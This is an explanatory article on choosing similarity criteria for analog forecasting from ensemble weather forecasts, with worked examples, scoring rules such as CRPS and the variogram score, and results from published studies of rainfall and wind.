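# Similarity Criteria for Analog Forecasting from Ensemble Forecasts

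## How forecasts are made from similar past cases

Analog forecasting predicts conditions such as the weather or the flow of a river from similar past cases. A forecaster keeps an archive of old forecasts from a computer model, each with the observation that followed it. When a new forecast arrives, a program searches the archive for analogs, which are past cases whose forecasts resemble the new one. The observations from those cases make up a probabilistic forecast. If rain fell on seven of the ten dates with the most similar forecasts, the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain.

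The similarity criterion is a number computed between the current forecast and each past forecast to rank the past cases, and a lower number means a closer resemblance. For one temperature at one station, it can simply be the size of the difference between the two forecast values. But weather centres now issue ensemble forecasts, which consist of dozens of model runs for the same time, and each run covers many variables, places and lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). Two ensemble forecasts may have the same average but differ in how widely their runs vary, or have similar temperatures but different winds. Researchers have not settled how much of this a criterion should compare. Some criteria compare only the average of the runs, some also compare their spread, some compare the whole forecast, and some use a measure of distance learned from data.

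### Ensemble forecasts and their faults

A weather model computes a forecast from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Small errors in that estimate grow, and a single run doesn't show how large they have become. Since 1992 the big weather centres have therefore run their models many times, with slightly different starting states or model physics. These runs form an ensemble, and each run is a member. The average of the members is the ensemble mean, and their standard deviation is the spread, which should be large when the weather is hard to predict. Members that come from random perturbations are exchangeable, meaning that they are statistically alike and their numbering carries no information. For example, member 7 today has no special connection to member 7 of last Tuesday.

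Raw ensembles are often biased (too warm or too windy on average, for example) and too narrow, so the truth falls outside the range of the members more often than it should. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, used wind speeds from 9,246 stations between July and November 2025 to check the two ensembles that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs side by side, one physics-based and one built on machine learning. Both were much too narrow and slightly biased, the machine-learning one more so. These faults shrank at longer lead times but did not disappear.

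Hamill and Whitaker (2006), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, trace faults in ensemble forecasts to errors in the model and to weaknesses in the way centres construct the ensemble. Rain and near-surface weather are affected most, because much of what produces them happens at scales smaller than the model's grid. The members also usually share one model, so if that model is too warm in a certain valley, every member is too warm there and the spread does not show the error.

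### One analog forecast, step by step

Suppose a forecaster wants tomorrow's noon temperature at one station. In this invented example, a five-member ensemble gives 11.2, 11.8, 12.0, 12.3 and 12.7 °C, so the ensemble mean is 12.0 °C and the spread is about 0.6 °C. The archive covers eight earlier noons, and the similarity criterion is the absolute difference between ensemble means.

| Past day | Ensemble mean (°C) | Difference from 12.0 | Observed (°C) | Order of similarity |
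|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 3 |
| B | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 8 |
| C | 11.6 | 0.4 | 11.4 | 4 |
| D | 15.1 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 7 |
| E | 12.1 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 1 |
| F | 10.4 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 5 |
| G | 11.8 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 2 |
| H | 13.9 | 1.9 | 13.0 | 6 |

The forecaster keeps the K = 4 closest cases, which are days E, G, A and C. The temperatures observed on those days, 9.8, 12.3, 10.9 and 11.4 °C, form the new ensemble. Its mean is 11.1 °C, almost a degree below the raw forecast, because the model ran too warm on most of the similar days. Its spread is 1.0 °C instead of 0.6 °C, because the observations on those days varied more than the current model runs do. The chance of a temperature below 11 °C is two in four, or 50 percent, compared with zero in the raw ensemble.

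The forecaster corrected the bias and the spread without knowing what caused them, because past observations already reflect the model's errors. The same counting works for any event. In an example from Hamill and Whitaker, three of four analog days had more than 10 mm of rain at one point on the map, so the probability of exceeding 10 mm there is 75 percent.

Real archives hold thousands of cases, and forecasters usually keep a few tens of analogs. A small K gives coarse probabilities (with four analogs they move in steps of 25 percentage points) that depend heavily on which days are in the archive. A large K makes the probabilities more stable but includes days that were not very similar. Hamill and Whitaker tried 10, 25, 50 and 75 analogs and generally found smaller sets best for heavy rain and for short lead times.

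Statisticians class the procedure as a k-nearest-neighbours method, and it is not limited to weather. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (2026) applies it to the speed of the particles streaming from the sun. Each case consists of the last 12 hours of observations, the model's predictions for those hours, and its predictions for the days ahead. Two cases can therefore be similar in how well the model has recently performed as well as in what it predicts next.

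### Why the search stays local

In theory the method needs very few assumptions. Hamill and Whitaker start from an archive of nearly infinite length and a climate that does not change. The forecaster could then find any number of past forecasts practically identical to today's, and the observations on those dates would give the correct probability distribution, however poor the model. If $s$ past forecasts are practically identical to the current one, and $y_1, \dots, y_s$ are the observations that followed, the probability of exceeding a threshold $T$ is

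$$P(y > T) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} I(y_k > T),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

No archive is long enough to contain close matches for the whole globe. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz looked for pairs of similar states in five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, comparing the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 grid points. He reported "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". In 1994 Huug van den Dool calculated that finding two states that agree within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would require a library of about 10^30 years. Both men compared observed states, but close matches are at least as hard to find among forecasts, and an ensemble forecast has more numbers to match.

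Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, put the difficulty into a formula. If the archive holds $L$ independent cases, and the states differ from one another in about $d$ independent ways, then the distance to the $k$-th closest case is on average roughly

$$\langle r_k\rangle \approx \left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d}.$$

To halve the distance, the forecaster needs $2^d$ times as many cases, which is 8 times as many for $d = 3$ and over a million times as many for $d = 20$. The formula also explains why Lorenz found many mediocre matches. The 40th closest case is about 4.5 times as far away as the second closest when $d = 2$, but only 1.16 times as far away when $d = 20$, so the cases are all about equally distant and none is close. Finding many good analogs is even harder than finding one. If 10,000 independent cases are just enough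 to find one match of a given quality when $d = 10$, finding 40 matches of that quality in the same archive requires reducing $d$ to about 6.

To find close matches, forecasters limit what they compare. A forecast for Washington, D.C., needs past forecasts that match around Washington, but Hamill and Whitaker see no need for them to match far away. When the search is confined to a local region, a few decades of archived forecasts usually contain many close analogs. Hamill and Whitaker also suggest matching only the variable of interest, or comparing only the ensemble mean, or the mean and spread, instead of the individual members. These simplifications make close matches easier to find but discard information that might have helped to choose among them. An archive of moderate length may be preferable to a very long one because the climate and the observing network change.

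### Three uses of the selected cases

One method, the analog ensemble (AnEn), uses the observations from the analog dates directly as the forecast, as with the four temperatures above. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it cannot contain a value that is not in the archive.

The analogs can also serve as training data for ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a regression that turns the ensemble mean and spread into a full probability distribution. The forecaster fits the regression to past dates with similar forecasts rather than to the most recent weeks or months, which is the common practice.

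When a forecast covers several margins (combinations of variable, place and lead time), the analogs can supply a dependence template, a pattern for how the margins vary together. The forecaster first calibrates each margin separately, then reorders its values to match the rank order of the observations on the analog dates. If warm values in two margins occurred together in those observations, they are also paired in the forecast.

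EMOS recurs throughout the literature on analogs, both as a partner and as a rival. For temperature it usually issues a normal distribution, and for wind speed Kocsis and Baran cut that distribution off at zero. In their version the centre $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ depend on the ensemble mean $\bar f$ and the ensemble variance $S^2$ (the square of the spread) through four coefficients:

$$\mu = a + b^2 \bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2.$$

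A computer chooses $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to give the forecasts the best possible score on the training cases. If the raw ensemble was too narrow in those cases, $c$ or $d$ is larger, which makes the issued distribution wider.

The EMOS regression needs enough cases to estimate its coefficients reliably. Kocsis and Baran trained on the latest 60 days at each station and found that 30 days gave unstable results at lead times beyond ten days. For precipitation, where many records are zero, Lakatos, Lerch and colleagues used 1,816 days in *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022). A forecaster who trains EMOS on analogs therefore cannot select them as strictly as one who needs twenty observations for an AnEn.

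Dependence templates also come from sources other than analogs. The basic Schaake shuffle copies the rank order of past observations on randomly chosen dates, and ensemble copula coupling copies the rank order of the current raw ensemble.

### Calibration, sharpness and the rank histogram

A forecast is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events occur. For example, it rains on about 70 percent of the occasions when the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Joint calibration requires the same of several quantities taken together, including the dependence between them. A temperature forecast and a precipitation forecast may each be calibrated and still give the wrong probability that heavy precipitation will coincide with a temperature just above freezing.

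Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. It can be measured without observations, for example by the average width of the interval that should contain 90 percent of outcomes. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Kocsis and Baran included a reference forecast made up of only the last 50 wind speeds observed at the station. Its intervals contained almost exactly the right share of outcomes, but it was of little use for telling a calm day from a stormy one. The usual aim in the field is therefore to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

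If the model had no skill, any weather could follow similar forecasts, and the analogs would reproduce the local climate. Hamill and Whitaker point out that as the model improves, the analog forecast becomes sharper and stays reliable.

The rank histogram is the standard plot for checking calibration. For each past forecast, the verifier ranks the observation among the K members, from 1 (below all members) to K + 1 (above all members). If the noon temperature in the example turns out to be 10.5 °C, it is below all five raw members and has rank 1 of 6. Among the four analog values, it falls between 9.8 and 10.9 and has rank 2 of 5. In a calibrated ensemble the observation is equally likely to take any rank, so after many forecasts the bars, which count how often each rank occurred, have about the same height. The next table shows invented counts for four five-member ensembles over 600 forecasts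 each, so a perfectly flat histogram would have 100 in every bar.

| Ensemble | Rank 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 104 | 97 | 101 | 95 | 102 | 101 | 0.03 |
| Too narrow (U-shaped) | 180 | 72 | 48 | 48 | 72 | 180 | 0.53 |
| Too wide (hump-shaped) | 40 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Too high (sloping) | 175 | 145 | 115 | 85 | 55 | 25 | 0.45 |

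A U-shaped rank histogram means that observations often fall at or beyond the edges of the ensemble, so the members lie too close together. A hump means that observations fall near the middle too often because the ensemble is too wide. A slope indicates bias. If the low ranks are overfull, the observations tend to be lower than the forecasts. Kocsis and Baran's raw wind forecasts produced U shapes with a slight excess in the low ranks, so the ensembles were too narrow and their wind speeds somewhat too high.

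The last column condenses the histogram into one number. With $\rho_r$ as the share of cases in which the observation had rank $r$, the reliability index is

$$\mathrm{RI} = \sum_{r=1}^{K+1}\left|\rho_r - \frac{1}{K+1}\right|.$$

The index measures how far the histogram departs from flatness, with zero meaning perfectly flat. It does not show the direction of the departure, so one also has to look at the histogram's shape. For several margins, Lakatos and colleagues rank the observation and every member within each margin, average each one's ranks across the margins, and then rank the observation's average among the members' averages. The resulting histogram is read in the same way.

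### Scores

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes in calibration and sharpness together for a single quantity. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$ and an observation $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z) - I(z \ge y)\bigr)^2\,dz = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term on the right is the average distance between forecast and observation, and the second gives credit for half the average distance between two draws, without which a forecaster would do best to issue a single value every time. The unit is that of the forecast quantity.

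For the analog ensemble above and an observation of 10.5 °C, the four members have absolute errors of 0.7, 1.8, 0.4 and 0.9 °C, which average 0.95 °C. The six pairs of members differ by 1.1, 1.6, 2.5, 0.5, 1.4 and 0.9 °C, or 8.0 °C in total. Each pair counts twice among the 16 possible ordered draws, and the other four draws pair a member with itself and add nothing, so the average difference is 16.0/16 = 1.0 °C. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, or 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 °C. The same calculation for the raw ensemble gives 1.50 − 0.28 = 1.22 °C.

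A single case can't show which forecast is better in general. With an observation of 12.0 °C, the raw ensemble would have scored better, at 0.12 against 0.55. Researchers therefore average scores over many forecasts, and often report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average score to that of a reference forecast. Kocsis and Baran found that both raw ECMWF ensembles had a worse average CRPS for wind than a reference made of the last 50 observations, and that EMOS improved both substantially.

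The energy score extends the CRPS to $L$ margins at once. Here $L$ counts margins, no longer archived cases. The members $\mathbf f_1, \dots, \mathbf f_K$ and the observation $\mathbf y$ become lists of $L$ numbers, and the ordinary straight-line distance replaces the absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}\lVert \mathbf f_m-\mathbf y\rVert - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{m<n}\lVert \mathbf f_m-\mathbf f_n\rVert,$$

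where the first sum runs over all members and the second over all pairs of members, each pair counted once.

The variogram score compares differences between margins. With $f_k^{(i)}$ as the value of member $k$ in margin $i$, weights $\omega_{ij} \ge 0$ and an order $p$, which Lakatos and colleagues set to 1, it is

$$\mathrm{VS}^p = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\omega_{ij}\left(\bigl|y^{(i)}-y^{(j)}\bigr|^p - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|f_k^{(i)}-f_k^{(j)}\bigr|^p\right)^2.$$

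Lower values are better for both the energy score and the variogram score, but the two respond differently to errors in the dependence between stations. For example, two neighbouring stations might both record 11 °C, with two forecasts of two members each. The members are (10, 10) and (12, 12) in the first forecast, where the stations are cold or warm together, and (10, 12) and (12, 10) in the second, where one is warm when the other is cold. Each station has the values 10 and 12 in both forecasts, so its CRPS is the same. The energy score is also the same, at 0.71. The variogram score, with all weights equal to 1, is 0 for the first forecast and 8 for the second. But it is unaffected by a bias shared by both stations. Members of (20, 20) and (22, 22) would also score 0 despite being about ten degrees too warm, which is a good reason to report both scores.

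Real forecasts show the same effect. Lakatos and colleagues calibrated wind forecasts separately for each lead time from one to ten days. Calibration improved the CRPS over the raw ensemble at every station they examined, but it worsened the variogram score for the ten days together because calibrating each lead time separately destroyed the link between one day's wind and the next.

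## Why the choice of distance affects calibration and sharpness

A similarity criterion affects a forecast only by determining which past days supply the observations. Its effect is easiest to see with an archive long enough to always contain close matches. In practice, forecasters have only a few years of data, so many of the selected days are not very similar, which causes further problems.

A criterion's features are the quantities it compares. Comparing the ensemble mean at one station uses one feature, and comparing the mean and the spread at six stations uses twelve.

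### With an unlimited archive

In the ideal case that Hamill and Whitaker start from, an unlimited archive and an unchanging climate, the forecaster can keep only those past days whose features equal today's exactly. The observations on those days are random draws from the distribution of the outcome given the features. If $Y$ is the outcome and $Z$ stands for the features, then as the number of analogs grows the analog ensemble approaches

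$$F(y) = P(Y \le y \mid Z).$$

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call such a forecast ideal relative to the information behind it, and prove that every ideal forecast is calibrated. This is because outcomes on all the days with the same features as today follow the forecast distribution, which the forecaster took from those days. The same is true of every other group of days with equal features. Each group therefore has a flat rank histogram, and the sum of flat histograms is also flat.

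This argument holds even if the features are poor. With no features, every past day is equally similar, and the forecast is the local climate. That forecast is also calibrated, like Kocsis and Baran's reference forecast made of recent wind speeds. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecaster who knows only long-term averages with one who has a perfect weather model, and attributes the whole difference in sharpness to the information each uses.

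An example from Gneiting and Ranjan shows how much calibrated forecasts can differ in sharpness. Each day's outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of that distribution varies from day to day, also with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who knows each day's mean issues 90 percent intervals 3.3 units wide, while one who knows only the climatology issues intervals 4.7 units wide. Both sets of intervals contain 90 percent of the outcomes, but the average CRPS is 0.564 for the first forecaster and 0.798 for the second.

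Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that more information never worsens the average score of an ideal forecast under any strictly proper score, such as the CRPS. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only for a forecaster who issues the true distribution. Adding a feature leaves the average score unchanged only if the outcome doesn't depend on that feature once the other features are fixed. With an unlimited archive, adding the ensemble spread to a criterion that compares the mean is therefore harmless, and it helps if days with the same mean but different spreads have different distributions of outcomes. The theorem applies only when one set of features contains the other, so it does not settle whether temperature alone is a better feature than wind alone.

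With an unlimited archive, the distance formula does not change the selected days, because squared differences, absolute differences and any positive weights all give a distance of zero for the same days. The formula and the weights matter when the archive has too few exact matches.

### What it costs to ignore the spread

Suppose the forecaster knows the mean outcome every day, and days differ only in their uncertainty. Outcomes are normally distributed around the mean, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the days (calm days) and 3 on the other half (uncertain days). The ensemble spread shows which kind of day it is. If the similarity criterion compares both mean and spread, all the analogs are the same kind of day as today. If it compares only the mean, half the analogs are calm days and half are uncertain days, whichever kind today is.

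An ideal normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 0.564 on calm days, 1.693 on uncertain days, and 1.128 overall. For the forecast that ignores the spread, the observation is one more draw from the mixed distribution, so the average CRPS is half the average difference between two draws. Two draws with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ differ on average by $\sqrt{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/\pi}$. A quarter of all pairs come from two calm days and differ by 1.128, half come from one day of each kind and differ by 2.523, and a quarter come from two uncertain days and differ by 3.385. The average difference is 2.390, so the average CRPS is 1.195.

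| Days | CRPS, mean only | CRPS, mean and spread | 90% interval, mean only | Outcomes inside it | 90% interval, mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.631 | 0.564 | ±3.85 | 99.99% | ±1.64 |
| Uncertain | 1.759 | 1.693 | ±3.85 | 80.0% | ±4.93 |
| All | 1.195 | 1.128 | ±3.85 | 90.0% | ±3.29 on average |

Ignoring the spread raises the average CRPS by less than 6 percent, although the forecast is three times as uncertain on one kind of day as on the other. *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for this increase. If the true distribution is $G$ and the forecaster issues $F$, the expected CRPS rises by $\int (F(z)-G(z))^2\,dz$. The mixed distribution lies halfway between the calm and the uncertain one, so the increase is 0.067 on both kinds of day. That is 12 percent of the score on calm days and 4 percent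 on uncertain days.

Ignoring the spread may matter more to a user than the CRPS suggests. The chance that the outcome exceeds the mean by more than 3 units is 0.1 percent on calm days and 16 percent on uncertain days, while a forecast based on the mean alone gives 8 percent every day. Someone who takes precautions at 10 percent would never take them if they relied on that forecast. But a user who needs only the median gains nothing from the spread, since the median is the same on both kinds of day. Holzmann and Eulert construct a similar case for any other quantile.

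The usual checks miss the fault. The rank histogram over all days is flat because a hump from the calm days and a U shape from the uncertain days cancel. The forecast is even auto-calibrated, meaning that the outcomes follow a given forecast distribution on the days when the forecaster issues it. According to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), auto-calibration is the strongest kind of calibration that one can define from forecasts and outcomes alone. Calibration within subgroups is a stronger requirement, and to check it here a verifier has to sort the days by spread and draw a histogram for each group.

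### When close matches run out

Two years of daily forecasts contain no exact matches, so the forecaster takes the closest days available. How close they are depends strongly on the number of features. Let the archive hold 731 days, of which the forecaster keeps 17, and let each of $d$ independent features vary evenly between 0 and 1. (The 17 analogs, and the 6, 12 and 102 features in the table below, are the counts from an Austrian wind study.) The 17 closest days lie in a box around today's values that extends equally far in every feature. A box with side $s$ contains a share $s^d$ of all days, and it has to contain 17 out of 731, or 2.3 percent. Its side is therefore

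$$s = \left(\frac{17}{731}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The last column of the table applies this to a feature that is a forecast wind speed varying evenly between 0 and 15 m/s.

| Independent features | Side of the box (share of the range) | Range of forecast wind among the analogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 m/s |
| 6 | 0.53 | 8.0 m/s |
| 12 | 0.73 | 11.0 m/s |
| 102 | 0.96 | 14.5 m/s |

With 12 features, the forecast winds on the "similar" days differ by up to 11 m/s, so the analog ensemble averages over many different weather situations and drifts towards climatology. It may stay roughly calibrated over all days, but it loses the sharpness that the extra features could have provided. A useless feature, which does no harm in an unlimited archive, now widens the range of values accepted for every useful feature. Even a useful feature such as the spread can lose its value when the criterion compares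 it along with eleven others, because the selected days may again be a mixture of calm and uncertain ones.

Real features are much less independent than this. When the wind is strong at one station, it is usually strong at the next station and three hours later. If 102 features rose and fell together perfectly, they would amount to a single feature, and the box would again cover 2 percent of the range. The size of the box therefore depends on the number of independent ways in which the cases differ. Platzer and colleagues call this number the local dimension and use it in their distance formula. They estimate it from the distances to the closest cases, which a forecaster can do for any archive.

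They tried this on five years of hourly winds over the sea off Brittany, from a weather model combined with observations. Each hour had two wind components at 8,190 grid points, or more than 16,000 numbers, but the local dimension averaged only 16 and was mostly between 7 and 19. Other distance formulas, such as the sum of absolute differences or the largest single difference, gave nearly the same dimension. The distance to the closest case was rarely more than 30 percent of the distance to the farthest, so the search still separated similar hours from dissimilar ones.

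Even so, 16 features are a lot for a short archive. If they were independent, the box in the calculation above would have a side of 0.79. Consecutive hours also have similar weather, so Platzer and colleagues estimate that the archive's roughly 40,000 hours were equivalent to only 1,500 to 3,000 independent cases.

Forecasters usually search only near the same calendar date to keep the climate comparable, which further reduces the number of past cases available. For the Brittany winds, this restriction made little difference because the closest cases tended to come from the same season.

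### How many analogs to keep

Using only a few analogs adds error even if they are perfect matches. When $K$ observations come from exactly the right distribution, their average CRPS is $1 + 1/K$ times that of the distribution itself. Seventeen perfect analogs therefore raise the average CRPS by 5.9 percent, as much as ignoring the spread does in the example above, and fifty raise it by 2 percent.

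Resin and colleagues use such a random sample as an example of a forecast that is not auto-calibrated. If the true chance of rain is 10 percent, none of 17 perfect analogs has rain about one time in six. The forecast chance of rain is then zero, but it still rains on a tenth of those occasions. The rank histogram is flat nonetheless, because the observation and the analogs come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely.

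More analogs reduce this noise, but they come from farther away. Pic and colleagues put the two effects into one bound. For $K$ analogs from $N$ independent past cases with $d \ge 2$ features, and a distribution of outcomes that changes at most in proportion to the change in the features, the expected CRPS exceeds the ideal by at most

$$A\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^{2/d} + \frac{M}{K}.$$

The term with $A$ is the error due to the analogs' distance, and $A$ is large when the outcome depends strongly on the features. The term with $M$ is the sampling noise, and $M$ is an upper limit on the average CRPS of the ideal forecast. The bound is smallest when $K$ grows in proportion to $N^{2/(d+2)}$, and it then shrinks by the same factor that $K$ grows. If the archive becomes 16 times as long, the best $K$ is 4 times as large for two features, twice as large for six, and about 1.5 times as large for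 twelve. The bound falls to a quarter, a half and about two thirds of its former value, respectively.

Pic and colleagues prove that no other method can improve faster than analogs for every distribution that meets the same conditions. A regression such as EMOS can do better with a short archive, but only by assuming more about how the outcome depends on the forecast, and those assumptions may be wrong.

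Platzer and colleagues tested different values of $K$, the number of analogs, on two versions of a toy model of the atmosphere, with dimensions of about 8 and 12. The second version needed an archive 100 times as long to make the archived states equally dense. They forecast the future state from the weighted average of what followed 5, 15, 25, 50 or 75 analogs. For short forecasts, 5 analogs did worst in both versions, because the archived states contained a little noise and 5 were too few to average it out. Using 15 to 75 analogs made little difference in 12 dimensions, but in 8 dimensions 50 or 75 did worse than 15 or 25. For longer forecasts in 8 dimensions, 5, 15 and 25 analogs did better than 50 and 75. These were forecasts of a single value, so the test does not measure calibration.

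The results agree with the distance formula, since in many dimensions the extra cases are hardly farther away. With 12 features in the box calculation, going from 17 analogs to 68 widens the box only from 0.73 to 0.82 of the range, and the penalty from sampling noise falls from 5.9 to 1.5 percent. This doesn't justify adding features, because the 17 closest days were already far away. Hamill and Whitaker's finding that smaller sets work best for heavy rain and short lead times also agrees with the formula. Days with heavy rain have few close neighbours, and at short lead times the outcome depends closely on the forecast, so distant cases degrade the forecast more.

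### Why extreme forecasts come out too mild

When the current forecast is near the middle of the archive, some analogs lie above it and some below, and the errors partly cancel. When the forecast is extreme, almost all the past cases are milder. In the box calculation, a day might have a forecast wind of 15 m/s, the top of the range, with all other features in the middle of theirs. The forecast winds on the 17 closest days then average 14.8 m/s if wind is the only feature, 12.8 m/s with six features and 12.1 m/s with twelve. The observations from those days are correspondingly too low.

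In *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind Power Forecasts for Rare Events*, Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues (2018) report this underestimation in real wind forecasts. They found that it grows as the predicted event becomes rarer and depends on the difference between the current forecast and the average forecast on the analog days. Their correction adds this difference to each analog observation.

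In the temperature example, suppose the ensemble mean is now 16.0 °C, warmer than any forecast in the eight-day archive. The four closest days are D, H, A and E. The model forecast an average of 13.35 °C for these days, and the observations were 13.2, 13.0, 10.9 and 9.8 °C, which average 11.7 °C. The current forecast is 2.65 °C warmer than the average analog forecast, so the forecaster adds 2.65 °C to each observation and gets 15.85, 15.65, 13.55 and 12.45 °C, which average 14.4 °C. The model was 1.6 °C too warm on average on the analog days, and the correction assumes it has the same bias today. Two of the corrected values are higher than any temperature in the archive, which an uncorrected analog ensemble could not produce.

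The method assumes that when the forecast rises by one degree, the observation rises by one degree on average. That is not true of wind power, because a turbine's output rises steeply at moderate wind speeds and then levels off, so Alessandrini and colleagues use the turbine's power curve to calculate the adjustment. In tests on both wind observations from more than 500 stations in the United States and power data from a wind farm in southern Italy, the correction greatly reduced the underestimation. *Improving the analog ensemble wind speed forecasts for rare events* (2019) reports that the bias is worst with a short archive, and that at the American stations the correction also lowered the CRPS for winds above 10 m/s, mainly by making the forecasts more reliable.

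Analogs can still help with rare events. Odak Plenkovic, Kozul and Vujec, in *Evaluation of analog-based post-processing*, found improvements for rare high winds in some cases, particularly after a statistical correction that made forecasts of such winds more frequent. The remaining large errors came mostly from timing, when a storm began or ended later than forecast or the wind dropped briefly during it.

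### What the criterion can change

The effect of the criterion depends on how the forecaster uses the selected days. In an analog ensemble, the observations from those days form the forecast, so the criterion determines the whole distribution of each margin, and every problem described above affects it directly. Often the forecaster searches separately for each margin. *Improving ensemble extreme precipitation forecasts using generative artificial intelligence* (2024) uses a baseline that finds analogs for each location and lead time, then joins the values into complete trajectories with ensemble copula coupling. The criterion in that method does not affect the dependence between margins. If the forecaster uses the same dates for all margins, the observations keep their natural dependence, but one search has to match many more features.

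When the analogs serve as training data for EMOS, the similarity criterion affects the forecast only through the four fitted coefficients, which are then applied to today's ensemble mean and spread. In the example with calm and uncertain days, suppose the ensemble spread is correct, at 1 and 3. EMOS trained on days with a similar mean would estimate $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, which gives the right variance on both kinds of day and removes the 6 percent loss, even though the criterion ignores the spread. Choosing the training days by spread helps only if the model's errors differ between calm and uncertain days in a way that one set of coefficients cannot describe. The choice of criterion also harms extreme forecasts less, because the regression line continues beyond the training data, although this extrapolation may be wrong.

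The criterion has the least influence when the analogs are used as a dependence template. Suppose separate calibration has given the temperatures 9.8, 10.9, 11.4 and 12.3 °C at one station and 8.0, 8.9, 9.5 and 10.1 °C at another. These eight values, and therefore the CRPS at each station, stay the same whichever four dates the criterion selects. The dates determine only which value at the first station is paired with which value at the second. A better criterion can therefore improve the energy score and the variogram score, but only if the dependence between the stations differs from one kind of day to another. The calibration and sharpness of each margin stay the same.

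## Matching one central forecast: the ensemble mean or a single model run

Because extra features make close matches harder to find, many forecasters compare only a central forecast, either the ensemble mean or a single model run. For one variable at one place and time, that leaves one number to match, so even a two-year archive contains close matches.

A criterion that matches only a central forecast ignores the ensemble spread, but the scatter of the observations on the analog days still reflects the uncertainty. This scatter changes from day to day if the uncertainty depends on the central forecast, as it usually does for rain. Observed rainfall may range from 0 to 5 mm after a forecast of 1 mm, and from 5 to 70 mm after a forecast of 30 mm, so a search that matches only the mean finds more scatter on wet days. Ignoring the spread can therefore do less harm for a variable such as rain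 than in the earlier example with calm and uncertain days, where the mean was unrelated to the uncertainty.

A single run also takes far less computation than an ensemble. Fanfarillo, Roozitalab and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Forecasting using Deep Generative Models* that the analog ensemble needs only one model run for the new forecast, plus an archive of old runs and observations. The main computational demand is the memory and time for searching that archive. The model's recent performance can also give a clue to how reliable a single run is. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* takes recent performance into account because forecasters at the US Space Weather Prediction Center judge a model partly by it.

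### Matching rainfall maps over 25 years

Hamill and Whitaker ran the most detailed early test of matching the ensemble mean. They used a reforecast archive, which a weather centre makes by running one fixed version of its model on past dates so that the model's errors stay comparable over the years. Their archive contained a 15-member ensemble forecast for every day from 1979 to 2003, made with a coarse 1998 version of the US global model. They forecast 24-hour rainfall over the contiguous United States one to six days ahead and checked the forecasts against rainfall analyses on a 32-km grid.

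Their basic method compares the ensemble-mean rainfall at 16 model grid points, about 250 km apart, that surround a small target area. For each past forecast with the same lead time, the program computes the root-mean-square difference over the 16 points:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16}\left(\bar f_g - \bar a_g\right)^2},$$

where $\bar f_g$ is today's ensemble-mean rainfall at point $g$ and $\bar a_g$ is the past one. It considers only dates within 45 days of today's calendar date, because the model's biases may change with the season. The fine-scale rainfall maps from the closest dates then form the new ensemble for the target area, and the program repeats the search for the next area until it has covered the country. Since the maps are eight times finer than the model grid, the method also adds local detail that the model cannot resolve.

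Hamill and Whitaker scored the probabilities of exceeding 2.5 mm and 25 mm with the Brier skill score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The skill score compares the forecast's Brier score with that of climatology. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than climatology.

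| Method | 2.5 mm, day 1 | 2.5 mm, day 6 | 25 mm, day 1 | 25 mm, day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.084 | −0.255 | 0.053 | −0.056 |
| Raw ensemble, each member bias-corrected | 0.264 | −0.203 | 0.011 | −0.089 |
| Analogs of the mean rainfall (basic method) | 0.403 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.020 |
| Logistic regression | 0.411 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.022 |
| Analogs of each member | 0.406 | 0.069 | 0.186 | 0.013 |
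| Basic method plus precipitable water | 0.408 | 0.090 | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Basic method plus temperature and wind | 0.380 | 0.088 | 0.172 | 0.022 |
| Analogs by rank of the mean rainfall | 0.420 | 0.087 | 0.173 | 0.019 |
| Same, with 4 grid points instead of 16 | 0.419 | 0.079 | 0.186 | 0.018 |
| Same, with 16 points and smoothing | 0.426 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.022 |

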